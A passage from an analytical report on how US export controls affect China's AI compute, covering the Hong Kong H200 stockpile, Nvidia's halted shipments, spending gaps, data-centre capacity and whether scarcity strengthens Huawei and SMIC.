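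The losses would also be uneven. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they have their own data centres in China. Startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. Moonshot's K3 came closer to the leading American models than any earlier Chinese model, so the national total may understate the rule's harm to China's best developers.

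Buying Chinese chips instead is slow. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek have to wait more than a year for the newest chips, Ho says.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

A large part of the 2026 shortage was China's own choice. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The article, which relies on two anonymous sources, says that Chinese technology companies wanted the chips and attributes the government's decision to reluctance to depend more on American technology.

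An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so these chips would raise China's total by 12 to 16 per cent. They would replace more than half the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia presumably already had licences for these chips, and Beijing could let them in without a further decision from Washington.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who ran the company for about two weeks in November after Jensen Huang resigned, announced this on 17 November. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong while 600,000 were waiting there. It was also under political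 pressure in Washington over smuggling, which may have been the main reason it stopped shipments. Huang returned on 23 November, but Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee the company's compliance with export controls.

American policy may still have caused some of this indirectly. BIS has changed its policy on the H20 and the H200 several times, which gives Beijing good reason not to rely on Nvidia. But China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the first controls on AI chips, so Beijing might well have limited imports anyway.

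### Money and a worldwide shortage

Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Four Chinese companies spending at Alibaba's planned rate would spend about $71 billion a year, a ninth of the American total.

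That is the same as Parrack's nine-to-one ratio in computing power, so a shortage of money could explain a gap of this size without export controls. But the causes are hard to separate, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to budget for them. Alibaba's warning in November is an example. Brookings also names both causes and adds that limited capital is a particular problem for startups.

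AI chips and memory are scarce outside China too. Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers even in early 2025, and Chinese chip designs have to wait behind American orders at TSMC, according to the Asia Society commentary. Some Chinese companies would therefore have had to wait for chips even without US restrictions. But a worldwide shortage can't explain why Chinese buyers pay several times as much as others for HBM, and the controls are the obvious reason they do.

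Reports from 2025 that Chinese data centres were underused seem to be the evidence that fits worst with a chip shortage. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the idea that China's data centres are empty a "lazy assumption" and point out that published estimates of their capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. The American lead in data centres is therefore 2.3 to 1, much smaller than the American lead in AI computing power.

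These figures include data centres that do no AI work, but they suggest that China has less trouble finding buildings and electricity than finding chips. Empty halls with power but no chips would fit a chip shortage well. Idle chips would be better evidence against a shortage, but a high vacancy rate doesn't show that there are any. By November 2026, waiting lists were a year long and SMIC's factories were full, so there was little sign of a general surplus.

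The controls therefore explain much of the shortage but probably not all of it, and the 600,000 H200s are one part they don't explain. They limit Huawei's output by restricting its supply of HBM, they keep memory prices high, and since November they have threatened access to rented chips. Nobody knows how much more Chinese companies would have spent if Nvidia had been allowed to sell them any of its chips.

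### Whether scarcity builds a Chinese chip industry

Critics accept that the controls cause shortages but think they will backfire, because Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips buy from Huawei instead and help improve its software. The experts AFP interviewed for Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) similarly say that the restrictions reduce access to chips for now but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own production.

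The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed lifting the controls on memory chips and restricting only the most advanced technology, according to the Asia Society commentary, which disagrees with him. Lifting the controls would greatly increase China's computing power in the short run. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Those would equal about 4 million H100s, roughly as much computing power as all the chips Chinese companies now use. The benefit from slowing China's memory industry would have to be very large to justify that increase.

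The commentary replies to the critics that China's chip industry is still expensive and small. It estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of its yield of working chips. China also lacks HBM and the capacity to package it with processors. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

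This is a good answer about the present, but the critics are mostly worried about the future. SMIC's factories are full, so more demand can't produce many more chips right away, but it does give SMIC and its investors a strong reason to build more factories. In 2025 Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to Hutong Research, so Chinese chipmakers could gain a lot of business if it leaves.

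Deciding between them would require knowing when Chinese production would catch up, with and without the controls. Epoch AI's estimates run to 2028 and show Huawei still far behind Nvidia, even with CXMT making many times as much HBM as it does now. If the leading American companies are right that the next few years matter most for AI, a Chinese industry that catches up in the 2030s would be an acceptable consequence of the controls. If AI develops more slowly, the critics' argument is much stronger.

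The H200s in Hong Kong complicate the arguments of both critics and defenders of export controls. Critics hope that selling Nvidia's chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them, and defenders fear that it would give China much more computing power, but neither can happen if Beijing keeps the chips out. The Chinese government can protect Huawei's market by refusing imports, even if the United States allows the sales, as long as it is willing to leave its own AI companies short of chips.
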